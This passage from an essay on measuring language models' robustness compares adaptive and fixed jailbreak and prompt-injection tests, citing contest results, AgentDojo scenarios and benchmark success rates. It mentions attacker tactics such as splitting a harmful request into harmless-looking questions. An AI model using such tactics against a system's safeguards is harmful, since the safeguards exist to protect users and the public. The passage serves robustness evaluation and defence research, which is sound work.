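Finding the strongest attack is also harder for language models. PGD can follow a gradient through continuous pixel values, but text consists of separate words, and changing one can alter the model's behaviour unpredictably. Rando and colleagues observe that people still find better attacks on language models than optimisation does, whereas automated attacks on image classifiers surpassed human ones long ago. The contest results are consistent with this, but only by a narrow margin. Without a defined set of permitted inputs, there is also little basis for certificates like those from randomised smoothing.

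The systems under test keep changing too. Companies sometimes update their models without saying so, and outsiders often can't tell which filters are in place. Gray Swan, a professional tester, discovered that models could reason before answering in some of its earlier runs labelled "without thinking", because a default setting had changed.

Rando and colleagues consider the opposing view that jailbreaks could be a simpler problem than attacks on image classifiers, since a language model only has to avoid certain outputs in every context, whereas a classifier has to answer "guacamole" for a picture of guacamole but never for a picture of a cat. They reply that dangerous knowledge can take many forms, and that an attacker can split a harmful request into harmless-looking questions. They also accept that newer models are generally harder to attack, but argue that progress against average attacks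 is little evidence of robustness in the worst case.

### The case for fixed public tests

Adaptive tests can take far more queries than fixed ones. At 800 queries per scenario, the search by Nasr and colleagues could need 64,000 queries to test one defence on one model across their 80 AgentDojo scenarios. Running the fixed attack once on each scenario takes 80 queries. A small research group can run the fixed test on every version of a defence, and a company can repeat it after every update.

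Fixed tests are useful for catching regressions. If an update raises the success rate of known attacks from 1% to 10%, the developer can tell that the defence has weakened without needing a new attack. A filter that stops only familiar attacks also has some value, because many attackers will copy what they find online. Nasr and colleagues accept this, but warn that a defence which stops almost every attack in a public test often turns out to be one of the easiest to defeat.

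Fixed tests also give every model the same attacks, whereas an adaptive attacker may be better at attacking one model than another. The comparison is fair only if the attacks don't favour some models. Gray Swan's contests produce attacks tailored to the models they target, and those models then tend to do worse on the benchmark, so Anthropic reports results only for models that were not targets.

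Rando and colleagues make a related case for narrow, well-defined problems. They regard small image perturbations as a toy problem that still let researchers measure progress and compare methods, and they would like a similar problem for language models. That could mean limiting an attacker to a short prefix or a few changes to a sentence. Such a limit would act much like a radius, and researchers would again need to justify its size.

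A public test eventually becomes too familiar, but updating it makes old scores hard to compare. In July 2026, The Decoder reported attack success rates within 15 attempts of 2.0% for Opus 5 and 2.8% for Fable 5 on Gray Swan's benchmark. Anthropic's September card listed 4.8% and 6.5% for the same models. Between the two reports, the benchmark gained nine scenarios and 670 attacks, and the newer results included answers from fallback models.
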